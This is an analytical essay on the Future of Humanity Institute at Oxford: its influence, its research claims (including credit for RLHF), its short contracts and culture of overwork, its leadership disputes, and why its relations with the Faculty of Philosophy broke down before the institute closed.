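Katja Grace and colleagues, including FHI's Owain Evans, largely dealt with this problem in a survey published in 2018. They contacted everyone who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5% probability on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

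The survey's results also give a strong reason to distrust its forecasts. When the researchers asked some respondents about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the predicted time until a 50% chance of it happening rose to about 120 years. The gap is hard to justify, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, and experts in building AI aren't necessarily experts in forecasting it. Sandberg himself concludes that the main finding is a lack of consensus.

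He also writes that follow-up surveys showed "increasingly shorter timelines". This is true overall, but the change was abrupt. Respondents in 2022 put the date for an even chance at about 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey. A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, 2,778 authors put it at 2047. AI Impacts, a project Grace helped start, ran these later surveys, so the work continued after FHI's involvement ended, much as Sandberg's greenhouse model would predict.

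### Credit through former staff

In his 2024 article, Ough writes that Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback "after a period at FHI". In the 2025 book, Ough gives the same credit to Leike and Paul Christiano. Developers have widely used this method to make language models more helpful and better behaved, so it would be a major achievement to credit to the institute.

The method replaces a score written by a programmer with one learned from people's judgements. A person compares two examples of what an AI system has done and picks the better one. A second model learns from many of these comparisons to predict which behaviour people will prefer. The system then trains to do whatever that model scores highly.

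The best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and four others. They trained software to play video games and move simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of its behaviour. Christiano was at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind, and no author gave FHI as an affiliation. They acknowledged that their approach was basically the same as one Riad Akrour and colleagues had developed by 2012. Their advance was to make it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

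The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) doesn't claim the method as its own. Its list of key publications doesn't include the paper, and Sandberg doesn't cite it in his section on AI safety. He cites two other papers from 2017, both co-written by Evans, on having a person step in while a system learns. FHI researchers were therefore working on a related problem at the same time, and they stayed in touch with Leike, who appears in a photograph of a discussion at FHI in January 2018.

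The Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) describes Leike's move from a doctorate on AIXI, a purely theoretical learning agent, to experiments on AI safety. His time at FHI may have helped him make that change. But Ough doesn't describe in either passage what Leike or Christiano did at the institute, or how it led to the method. By his standard, Leike's doctoral university could claim the method too. Sandberg makes a similar leap when he mentions that an FHI alumnus, Jason Matheny, began the forecasting tournaments that led to research on unusually accurate forecasters. At most, such cases show that FHI attracted people who went on to do important work.

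### Two books and their readers

The best evidence of FHI's influence outside its own circle is the reception of two books. *Superintelligence* was a product of the institute. A study group there discussed the drafts, and those discussions led to several research papers. According to Ough, Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the dangers of AI.

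Bostrom's book had important readers, but its ideas were not all new. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a scholarly history of efforts to keep AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, begins with Alan Turing, who died half a century before FHI opened. Gathering scattered arguments into a book that technologists felt they had to read was a different achievement from originating them, though it may have mattered more.

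Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) at the United Nations in 2021, and Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations. The quotation is weak evidence that policy changed. The advisory work is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that officials wanted Ord's help. Sandberg calls *The Precipice* the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience. That claim depends on a narrow reading of "existential risk", because the astronomer Martin Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a popular book on threats to civilisation, in 2003.

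Citation counts would be a more systematic measure. Sandberg often describes papers as widely cited but gives no counts. His most specific claim looks wrong. He writes that a 2021 paper on government measures against COVID-19, by Jan Brauner and colleagues, became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of the journal *Science*. The journal's most-cited papers have tens of thousands of academic citations, far more than this one could have gathered in three years. Sandberg may have meant mentions in the news and on social media.

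Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician, gave a more personal assessment in a blog post three days after the closure. He called FHI "truly pioneering" in formulating profound questions about humanity's future, and credited it with beginning to answer them. He had visited only twice, but he wasn't a detached judge, having written a paper with Sandberg's colleagues on the long-term paths civilisation might take. His wording fits the record well, because FHI has a stronger claim to having made certain questions precise and respectable than to having asked them first.

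### Who lent prestige to whom?

The respectability came partly from Oxford, and commenters on the EA Forum argued over which side had gained more from the association. The argument began when one of them asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with the university at all, given that the institute brought in prestige and money. Another commenter, Rebecca, was baffled by the premise because she thought FHI had surely gained prestige from Oxford, rather than the other way round.

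The commenter Linch replied that most academic philosophy, even from famous universities, will be forgotten, while FHI's work might well last. Rebecca objected that influence and prestige differ. She said ideas can spread without anyone remembering who had them, and a person can be widely followed and still be embarrassing to associate with. Linch thought prestige was roughly the same as visible influence that had aged a little, as new money becomes old money.

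Arepo, a third commenter, doubted that FHI's output looked so impressive from the outside. He suggested that an ordinary philosophy faculty would find Moorhouse's list short for an institute that had run for nearly two decades, and that much of Bostrom's wider fame rested on a handful of papers. This is a fair point about how philosophers judge research, but it doesn't fairly measure FHI's productivity, because Moorhouse had picked highlights from a much longer list of publications. Nobody in the exchange offered citation counts or any other measure that might have settled the question.

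Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford early on and would repay it "with interest", though he acknowledged that the metaphor was imperfect because FHI lost nothing by repaying. The early part of his account is easy to support, since FHI started with no reputation of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI risk with no academic post, gained a foothold in academic publishing by writing with Bostrom. One FHI member told Sandberg that the institute had provided "legitimization", among other things, and much of that must have come from the university's name.

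It is harder to establish how much prestige FHI brought Oxford in return. *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* were written there, and politicians and technology executives paid attention to both. But an academic from another department told Ough that the Oxford philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI, so its reputation elsewhere may have counted for little in the Faculty. Near the end, FHI's staff discussed leaving the university to save the institute, and Ough reports that their attachment to Oxford's name was one reason they stayed.

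## How was the institute run, and what did that cost its staff?

Staff who valued Oxford's name also had to put up with its procedures, but Bostrom designed FHI to shield his researchers from most of them. Researchers had no teaching duties. Ough calls this arrangement a carapace. Bostrom told him that staff were like jewels, each needing its own setting to shine with as few distractions as possible. The protection grew with FHI's income. In the early years researchers still felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, but this eased later.

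In his advice to anyone who wants to start another FHI, Sandberg says the institute focused first on finding able people and letting them work on important questions, and gave very little attention to plans, procedures and hierarchy. It held few planning meetings, and most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally. One member told him that the "secret sauce" was the people and their intellectual culture, and that an administrator who merely copied the structure would fail.

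Much of the exchange of ideas happened by chance. Ough says that at lunch more than a dozen researchers typically squeezed into a kitchen with room for about six. Sandberg often stood around in a dripping raincoat because someone had started explaining an idea before he could reach his office. A neuroscientist, an engineer and a philosopher wrote the paper on the Fermi paradox together, which is good evidence that this way of working could succeed.

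The way FHI was run also hurt its research. When staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, someone suggested that too much of its work ended up in private Google documents and so had little wider effect. The suggestion received ten votes, and the most popular one received fifteen. FHI had few plans and little pressure to publish, so probably nobody had the job of turning drafts into papers.

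FHI's informal way of working also depended on people being in the building. After the move to Trajan House, unopened boxes stood in its rooms for months, senior staff came in less often, and the seminars eventually tailed off. The pandemic and the freeze explain much of this, but FHI also had few formal routines to fall back on when the conversations stopped.

### Two or three years at a time

FHI usually offered contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends this by saying that Oxford makes it practically impossible to fire anyone, so a short contract was the only way to part with someone who turned out to be a poor fit. Short contracts allowed FHI to take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired received an offer to extend their first contract. He thinks the system also favoured people who loved the work over "careerists".

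The 30% is a rough guess, and it probably reflects more than how well people did. Positions in the Research Scholars Programme were designed to last two years, and the freeze may have ended some contracts that FHI wanted to extend. Sandberg also doesn't say how many of the other 70% wanted to stay.

In the EA Forum thread about Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell objected to this part of the advice. He accepted short contracts for trying out untested junior researchers, but said that mid-career academics, especially those with families, would never leave a tenured post for one, even if they could contribute a lot to an institute. He added that people who refuse to risk their careers aren't necessarily careerists in the bad sense. ClimateDoc, a pseudonymous commenter, agreed and thought that such contracts probably cause a lot of mental health problems. ClimateDoc suggested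 that if the contracts were meant to get around Oxford's rules on dismissal, future founders might do better to avoid universities and offer reasonable job security.

Both objections are about short contracts in general, and neither commenter gave an example from FHI. But Sandberg isn't well placed to see the problem either, because he stayed for 18 years and people who never applied because of the terms would not appear in the institute's history.

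Short contracts also made FHI hire more often, a drawback that neither Sandberg nor these critics mention. Suppose an institute of 40 people gives everyone a contract of two and a half years and extends 30% of them once, for the same length. The average stay is then 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 3.25 years, so the institute has to fill about 12 posts a year to stay the same size. If people stayed for ten years on average, it would have to fill only four. FHI's real number was probably lower than 12, because Ord, Drexler and Sandberg all stayed to the end. Still, each appointment went through the Faculty's administrators, so the policy added to the paperwork that FHI complained about. It also meant FHI would shrink quickly if hiring stopped.

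### Who could get a job there

Sandberg says FHI itself cared little about credentials. He complains that Oxford's rules demanded a conventional background, by which he means a postdoctoral post at an elite university.

His view that this hurt minority candidates is plausible. If few members of a group hold such posts, a rule that requires candidates to hold one will exclude that group more than others. But he doesn't quote a rule, and Oxford hasn't given its side. Ough mentions one lost recruit, but a former member of Bostrom's team blamed that loss on the Faculty's slowness. Sandberg also calls the junior researchers who left after the freeze a "diverse cohort", so the rules may have been less of an obstacle for junior posts.

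FHI's own practices may also have limited who could work there. A two-year contract is harder to accept for someone with children or without savings, and so is unpaid work. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale Law School graduate who came as an unpaid intern and did chores such as looking after the coffee machine. He later became a junior administrator on very low pay, which Bostrom blamed on the university's salary rules. Bostrom told the story to show how devoted his staff were, but only people who could afford to work for nothing could have joined FHI this way.

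### The work behind the freedom

The operations staff handled Oxford's paperwork so that the researchers didn't have to. They had to get grants paid into accounts and new hires into their posts, and at the institute's peak they did this for about 40 staff plus visitors. Sandberg calls it a miracle that they kept things on track as well as they did.

He also writes that the most successful of them took part in the research discussions and helped write papers. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, one of the administrators Bostrom praised, was the lead author of the paper on natural extinction risk. Sandberg advises hiring curious people for such jobs and making sure they understand the institute's aims.

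At the end of Sandberg's history chapter, Bostrom praises the "heroic efforts" of this team. He recalls Snyder-Beattie working through his inbox in timed bursts at weekends, and the Yale graduate, whom he calls Carrick, volunteering for the lowliest office tasks. He says Tanya Singh worked "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays (!)" for weeks. He adds that even FHI's own researchers probably didn't fully appreciate what went on behind the scenes.

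Two former operations staff publicly questioned this kind of praise within three days of the closure. The first was Carrick Flynn, the Carrick of Bostrom's story, who commented as carrickflynn in the thread about Sandberg's report. He quoted Bostrom's praise but cut the part about himself. His comment received nearly as many votes as Moorhouse's list of insights.

Flynn thanked the operations staff for keeping FHI running until its ideas had spread. But he had mixed feelings about venerating them, because their sacrifices had "terrible consequences for their physical and mental health, family lives, and sometimes careers", and he wanted to discourage others from making the same sacrifices. He held Oxford responsible for the workload. He also identified himself as the administrator behind the 308 emails, so Sandberg is not the only source for that figure.

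Flynn also confirmed Singh's hours, writing that they sounded like hyperbole but weren't. A 22-hour day leaves only two hours for sleep, so it is hard to believe that anyone kept this up every day for weeks. Ough writes more cautiously that Singh "sometimes" worked such days. Even that would be an extraordinary amount to ask or allow anyone to work.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, posting as Sean_o_h, replied to Flynn the next day. He wrote that the "hero" culture had bothered him when he worked there and had contributed to his decision to leave. People at FHI praised colleagues for working "stupidly hard/long" but didn't invest in fixing "a clearly dysfunctional situation", he wrote, though he thought the praise was kindly meant. He believed the situation could have been fixed in his day, but that by the time of the freeze there may have been too much bad feeling on both sides. He also denied that the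 Faculty was the only cause of the workload.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn disagree about who was to blame, but both describe a culture of overwork, and they knew FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined before 2012, when he helped start the Cambridge centre, while Flynn appears in a photograph of the AI governance team that FHI launched in 2017. The overwork evidently began before both the freeze and the large grants that made FHI grow.

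There is less evidence for the harm that followed. Flynn doesn't say who fell ill or whose career suffered, and the remarks by Singh that Ough quotes don't mention her health. But Flynn admired FHI and blamed Oxford for its closure, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the institute had harmed its staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that FHI could have fixed the problem is harder to assess, because he doesn't say how, and FHI had little money for extra administrators in his time. He does say that he partly repaired relations with the Faculty and the Oxford Martin School for a while, so some improvement seems to have been possible without a large budget.

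### Cotton-Barratt's letter

Cotton-Barratt was a mathematician who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, and colleagues knew him for spotting promising people and steering them towards useful research. In August 2021 he resigned and set out his criticisms of FHI's management in a letter. Ough describes the letter as gentle and conciliatory in tone but serious in substance.

Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his reluctance to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought the poor delegation and the neglect of the university had harmed FHI. Ough paraphrases all this in a few sentences, without any examples the letter may have given.

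Others described Bostrom's habits to Ough in ways that fit the criticism. Bostrom came to the office in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. This gave him quiet and, Ough explains, made it easier to keep in touch with his wife and young son in Montreal, with whom he spent half the year. Staff rarely disturbed him. Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times in her five years at FHI, during part of which she was his executive assistant. Bostrom also kept a running score for FHI on a whiteboard, which staff believed he updated at night. He told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery". This was presumably a joke, but staff could see whether their director thought things were getting better or worse without knowing why.

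Bostrom gave his researchers the same protection from interruption that he wanted for himself. *Superintelligence* came out of his years of solitary work, and he might not have written it if he had spent his days on university business.

Cremer, the former research scholar, went further than Cotton-Barratt. She told Ough that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden signs that something was wrong at FHI. She thought his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but risky in the head of an institute with difficult politics. Ough reports no specific warning that Bostrom ignored. Cremer's description and Sandberg's picture of an institute with little hierarchy could both be accurate, though they seem at odds. Researchers may have been free to choose their topics while decisions about FHI as a whole waited for Bostrom, who was hard to reach.

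The letter eventually reached the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Ough writes that Cotton-Barratt was not responsible for this, but he doesn't say who passed the letter on or when. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He thought it came from effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI", and that he had written the letter hoping to help the institute become the best version of itself.

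In the remarks Ough quotes, Bostrom objects to the letter's effect but doesn't answer its criticisms or explain what the lost year consisted of. The letter can't have caused the freeze, which had begun the year before. It may have made the freeze harder to lift, since anyone in the Faculty who already doubted FHI's management could now cite one of its own programme heads. Cotton-Barratt took some risk of this when he shared the letter outside the institute, although staff could hardly have discussed his criticisms if he had sent it only to Bostrom.

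### The plan for a chief executive

One remedy FHI's senior staff discussed was for Bostrom to keep directing the research while a chief executive took over the management. Ough places these talks in the institute's troubled later years but doesn't date them or say why the plan was never carried out.

The plan would have addressed the complaints in Cotton-Barratt's letter by making someone other than Bostrom responsible for delegation, communication with staff and relations with the university. But a new title alone would probably not have been enough, since Bostrom had already had senior help with running FHI from Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017. A chief executive would have needed the authority to make decisions without Bostrom, who would have had to delegate more than Cotton-Barratt thought he was inclined to. Hiring an outside candidate would also have required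 an exemption from the freeze.

The lack of a second person in charge mattered in 2023, when the university suspended Bostrom. His staff asked the university to clarify FHI's position. According to Ough, it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. A chief executive might have had the standing to get an answer.

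## Why did relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy break down?

Relations had been bad for years by 2023, when the university refused to talk to FHI's staff about the institute's position. Former members disagree about whose fault this was. Those who spoke to Ough believe Oxford set out to choke the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator, thinks Bostrom handled the relationship badly. In other explanations, nobody in particular is at fault. FHI and the Faculty valued different kinds of work, and FHI may have grown too big for the Faculty to manage.

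These explanations could all be true. At the pub gathering that marked the closure, Ord called FHI's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Ough doesn't report which causes Ord had in mind.

Neither Ough nor Sandberg cites Faculty minutes, a letter announcing the freeze, or papers released under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to Oxford. The explanations therefore rest on a few public records and the memories of people almost all from FHI's side.

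### From new rules to a freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Ough doesn't attribute any particular decision to Timpson, who declined to comment. The timing is weak evidence of Timpson's influence, because in the same year FHI received its largest grant and opened the Research Scholars Programme and the doctoral scholarships. Any new chair would have faced a sharp rise in the work FHI created for the Faculty's office.

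Bostrom told Ough he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He recalled new rules, limits and procedures from that time and thought they were meant to slow the institute down. He gave no examples of them in the remarks Ough quotes, and he didn't want to discuss individuals.

The freezes on hiring and fundraising followed in late 2020, according to Ough. FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". Ough places the request before Cotton-Barratt's resignation in August 2021 but doesn't give a date, and he doesn't include Open Philanthropy's or the vice-chancellor's account.

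FHI was asking the head of the university to overrule a faculty at a donor's request. This was understandable, since Open Philanthropy had promised the largest donation in the Faculty's history. But it might have backfired, because universities are wary of letting donors influence how they are run. It would also have given a new grievance to anyone in the Faculty who already found FHI difficult.

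FHI's largest team, Dafoe's AI governance programme, left in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned the same year, and his critical letter later reached the Faculty. The freeze made it hard to replace anyone. FHI had been shrinking for about three years when the Faculty decided in late 2023 to let the remaining contracts lapse.

### Did Oxford mean to throttle FHI?

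In his article, Ough writes that every former staff member he spoke to believed that the freeze and other measures "were designed to throttle their work". In his book, he attributes the belief more loosely to "FHI staff". Staff could see the effects of the measures, but not Oxford's reasons for adopting them. A long hiring freeze will badly damage an institute that relies on two- and three-year contracts, whatever the purpose of the freeze.

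Their most concrete example is a COVID-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led during the first wave of the pandemic. According to Sandberg, it gave several governments tailored analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A donor offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was that the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

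Kulveit told Ough that the experience was frustrating, but he blamed it on universities processing grants too slowly for a crisis and doesn't describe it as sabotage. If Ough is right that the freeze began in late 2020, Kulveit probably ran into the problem before the freeze, because a second wave had already reached much of Europe by then. His story is therefore good evidence that Oxford was too slow for some of FHI's work, but weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop it. Ough reports the staff's view that such delays led to deaths, but nobody can check this without knowing what the forecasts would have shown and whether governments would have acted on them.

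Sandberg writes that a large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant went unspent because the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring and then imposed freezes. But according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donation was for "up to" that amount. The donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. If those funds depended on new appointments, some of the money may never have reached Oxford.

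This casts doubt on a pseudonymous commenter's claim, in the EA Forum thread about Sandberg's report, that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. The commenter appears to have inferred the figure from Sandberg's remark about the unspent grant. The earmark would also have made the hiring freeze more damaging, since the freeze could have cut off new money as well as new staff.

Sandberg's wording suggests that the Faculty was short of administrators before it stopped FHI's hiring. If its office was already struggling with FHI's appointments, a freeze could have been a crude way to stop the backlog from growing. Many universities also restricted hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic. That might help explain when the freeze began, but it hardly explains why the freeze lasted for years or covered fundraising.

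The fundraising freeze is the hardest part to explain. Chappell, the philosopher who criticised FHI's short contracts, was shocked by it, calling it extremely unusual and a sign of "extraordinary institutional hostility". The pseudonymous commenter drew almost the opposite conclusion, asking what problems at FHI could have led the Faculty to take such an unusual step, and why nobody had resolved them in the next two or three years.

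Universities seldom turn money away, so Chappell's surprise is understandable. But an institute gains little from raising more money if it can't spend what it already has. Charitable grants also often pay less towards a university's overheads than government research grants do, so an overstretched Faculty might have seen each new donation mainly as more work. Whether this was true of FHI's donations depends on how much its donors paid towards overheads, which Sandberg doesn't say.

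Other proposed motives are guesses. One former FHI member told Ough they wondered whether people were jealous of the institute. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the university had a "weird beef" with effective altruism that came from personal grudges. Both spoke anonymously, and Ough reports no incident that would support either theory.

### FHI's own conduct

Ó hÉigeartaigh has given the most detailed account of how FHI treated the Faculty. When he arrived in 2011, he found that his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. He started meeting the administrator monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. FHI's failure to do these things had been causing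 the administrator a lot of extra work.

After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport. Nobody else has described an attempt to repair the relationship. This one worked, but it happened nine years before the freeze, and Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that resentment was later too strong for the same approach to succeed.

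He wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over matters that had little to do with its research. He recalled Bostrom as stubborn about many small things, including fonts and expensive cups, and said FHI treated too many disagreements as battles to win against the Faculty or the university. These disputes took up staff time at both FHI and the Faculty, and left less goodwill for things that mattered. He also thought Bostrom's stubbornness had helped protect FHI's intellectual independence, but that Bostrom could have followed Oxford's procedures without giving that up.

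Ó hÉigeartaigh's most quoted judgement comes from the thread about Sandberg's report. A reader asked whether Oxford's behaviour came from worries about reputation, jealousy, a self-serving bureaucracy or "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that he expected garden-variety incompetence on Bostrom's part, in managing the relationship, to have been a big part of it. He would "predict" that it contributed more than anything else to the outcome. He later explained that he had borrowed the phrase from the question and would normally have put the point less bluntly, but he stood by it.

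His wording shows that he was inferring the cause of the closure from what he had seen years earlier. He worked at FHI for about four years and left long before the freeze. He says he was still working with Oxford to find solutions in 2022, but he doesn't say what he learned. He thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from such an old and large institution. He also thinks Bostrom knew what Oxford was like when he chose to work there.

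Flynn, who spent three and a half years at FHI, instead wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". His main example was the 308 emails he had exchanged over one small grant. He still defended Ó hÉigeartaigh against another commenter and said that people should take Ó hÉigeartaigh's account seriously, though he would divide the blame differently. Flynn compared managing the relationship to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other. He didn't explain the image, but it suggests that administrators felt pressure from both FHI and Oxford.

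Another participant, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, first argued that Bostrom's choices had kept FHI independent for longer than any similar institute. After talking privately to others who had worked there, he became more sympathetic to the view that FHI's lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had harmed both sides. These conversations are hearsay, but his shift is some evidence for that view because he had no wish to find fault with Bostrom.

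The specific offences on record are small. Ough writes that the university reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Someone also told him that FHI had bought a SIM card for a guest and failed to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. In his article, Ough calls the incident representative, but he leaves it out of his book. He doesn't name his source or say how much the card cost.

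FHI's behaviour could look quite different to the Faculty's administrators, who had to deal with the consequences when it ignored rules about email and travel. Those rules had a purpose, since an employer has to be able to retrieve its staff's correspondence and needs to know that they are insured abroad. But none of this could reasonably justify a freeze that lasted for years.

A former colleague, however, told Ough that Bostrom is "an extreme stickler for rules", referring to how strictly he observed the terms of his suspension. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, because a director can obey a direct order and still resist routine procedures that he considers a waste of time.

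### Papers and ideas

Niel Bowerman, the former assistant director, thought the two sides measured success differently. He told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was papers in prestigious journals that other academics cite often, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough adds that the gap widened as FHI became better known and attracted money with fewer conditions.

FHI's funding makes this plausible. The big grants freed researchers from the early pressure to write conventional papers, so FHI had less reason to produce work that the philosophers around it would admire.

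Bostrom described a similar difference in hiring. He told Ough that the Faculty thinks in terms of someone who teaches ancient philosophy for 40 years before someone else takes over the post. FHI wanted to hire quickly and change direction as new questions came up. Bostrom was caricaturing the Faculty, but a department that teaches undergraduates does have to cover the same core subjects every year.

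FHI's impatience also had a philosophical side. Bostrom argued in his paper on astronomical waste that any delay in reaching a flourishing future loses an enormous amount of value. Ough suggests that people who take this seriously could regard inefficiency as a profound wrong. This may describe the mood at FHI, but the argument gives little support to impatience with paperwork, because Bostrom concluded in the same paper that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed.

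Bowerman's contrast between papers and useful ideas is probably too sharp, because British universities also have a financial reason to care about influence outside academia. The Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of departments' research, helps decide how much public money they get. In 2021, publications and similar outputs made up 60% of a department's grade, and impact beyond academia made up 25%. An institute whose researchers advised governments and wrote bestsellers could have been useful to the Faculty.

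The Faculty's submission to the 2021 REF is one of the few documents in which it describes FHI. The Faculty listed the institute among its "major research centres", alongside the Uehiro Centre and GPI, and mentioned FHI's use of mathematics and the social sciences as well as philosophy. Universities had to submit these documents by March 2021, a few months after the freeze began, by Ough's dating. The Faculty was therefore still presenting FHI to assessors as an asset when the institute could not hire freely. Universities write such submissions partly to promote themselves, and this one doesn't show what Oxford's philosophers thought in private, but it is evidence against the idea that the Faculty was simply ashamed of FHI.

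In a statement to the Guardian that the Oxford Times also quoted, Bostrom said that FHI eventually came under "a pressure to conform" and suffered "death by bureaucracy". He doesn't explain what FHI had to conform to. Ough describes no attempt by the Faculty to change FHI's conclusions or choose its topics, so Bostrom probably meant procedures and hiring.

### Was the institute bigger than its host?

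Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it and attracted more attention and funding. He gives no numbers or source for the size comparison, and the public record doesn't support it if he means the number of academics.

The REF results show that Oxford entered 72 people in philosophy for the 2014 assessment. Sandberg estimates that FHI peaked at around 40 people, including operations staff. The figures are about five years apart, but the Faculty would have had to shrink by almost half for FHI to overtake it. In its REF submission, Oxford also mentioned more than a hundred graduate students and claimed that it may be the largest integrated centre of philosophical research in the world.

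Ough may have been using another measure. Many Oxford philosophers hold their posts jointly with a college, which shares the work of employing them, and the Faculty's members also include people with permanent posts in other departments. FHI's researchers depended much more heavily on the Faculty's own office. FHI may have been the largest single group for which that office handled hiring and grants, but nobody has published figures that would show whether it was.

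Turnover may have mattered more than size. If 72 philosophers each kept a post for 40 years, as in Bostrom's caricature, the Faculty would have to fill about two posts a year. An institute of 40 whose staff stayed for a little over three years on average would have to fill about 12 a year. The Faculty also had temporary posts to fill, so the real gap was smaller, but FHI could still easily have taken up a large share of the office's time with far fewer staff than the Faculty.

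FHI's work was also unfamiliar to the Faculty. Sandberg believes FHI's project with the insurer Amlin was Oxford philosophy's first collaboration with industry, so the Faculty's administrators presumably had little experience of such contracts. FHI also held conferences and hosted many visitors. According to Bostrom's statement in the Oxford Times, most of its researchers by the end were not philosophers. Philosophers were poorly placed to judge candidates in computer science or biosecurity.

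This explanation fits much of what both sides report, and it doesn't require the Faculty to have been malicious. If it is right, FHI's lack of cooperation did more damage, since an overworked office would have noticed every missing form. But it doesn't excuse the Faculty entirely. The Faculty had accepted a record donation, part of which the donors had earmarked for recruitment, and could have foreseen that FHI would need help with hiring.

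### Attempts to get out

Ough reports that FHI's senior staff discussed ways out of the Faculty of Philosophy, including joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether. He dates these discussions only to the institute's troubled later years.

A college might have appealed to FHI because Oxford's colleges govern themselves and employ their own staff. FHI could have kept an Oxford address while escaping the Faculty's administrators. The advantage of Physics would have been that physicists often work in large groups on temporary grants and their administrators are used to frequent hiring. Ough doesn't say which college FHI had in mind or whether it ever made an offer.

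The talks with Physics evidently went further, because Ough describes them as discussions between FHI and that faculty. FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move, but Ough reports this only as a suspicion and quotes nobody from Physics. The motive is also unclear, because if the Faculty of Philosophy wanted to be rid of FHI, it could have let Physics take it. Perhaps it wanted to keep FHI's money, or thought another part of Oxford would inherit the same problems. Physics may equally have decided for itself that it didn't want an institute with such a difficult history.

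Leaving the university would not have required another department's agreement, and GovAI left in 2021. Staff hesitated because they valued their connection with Oxford. They would also have had to find out whether they could take Open Philanthropy's funding with them, since a grant to a university doesn't automatically transfer when the people working on it leave.

The Future of Humanity Foundation, an outside charity, dates from 25 March 2020, before the freeze on Ough's timeline. Its Charity Commission entry lists supporting FHI's charitable work among its purposes. The charity could have been preparation for FHI's departure, but it could equally have been a convenient way to collect donations, and Ough doesn't connect it with the rescue plans. It later fell more than 18 months behind with its accounts for the year to March 2023.

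Bostrom seems to have been ready to leave by the end. Commenters in the thread about Sandberg's report noticed that Bostrom's website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a company that dates from August 2023, the month he returned from suspension and a few months before the Faculty's decision on the contracts. He also wrote on the website that FHI had "basically served out its purpose", and complained about the stifling Faculty bureaucracy. He apparently wrote this before the formal closure, because a separate update at the end gives the date of 16 April.

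### The reason Oxford gave

In its public statement, which the Oxford Times printed in full, Oxford refers to a review of research structures but makes no complaint about FHI. It says researchers elsewhere in the university will probably continue FHI's work. The statement doesn't identify who made the decision or mention the freeze.

Bostrom told Ough that the university had given him a more specific explanation: it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He said it also denied any connection with his 1996 email. Bostrom is the only source for this account. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted it, but Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions only by repeating its old statement, so its failure to contradict Bostrom shouldn't count as confirmation.

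The explanation is believable for the years around 2020, when, even by Sandberg's account, the Faculty had too little capacity to process FHI's appointments. It is less convincing for 2024, because by then FHI was much smaller and needed far less administration. The freeze had also made it harder for FHI to use its own money to hire administrators, and the Faculty had only partly replaced Singh. Oxford had therefore helped create the shortage that it reportedly gave as its reason for closing FHI.

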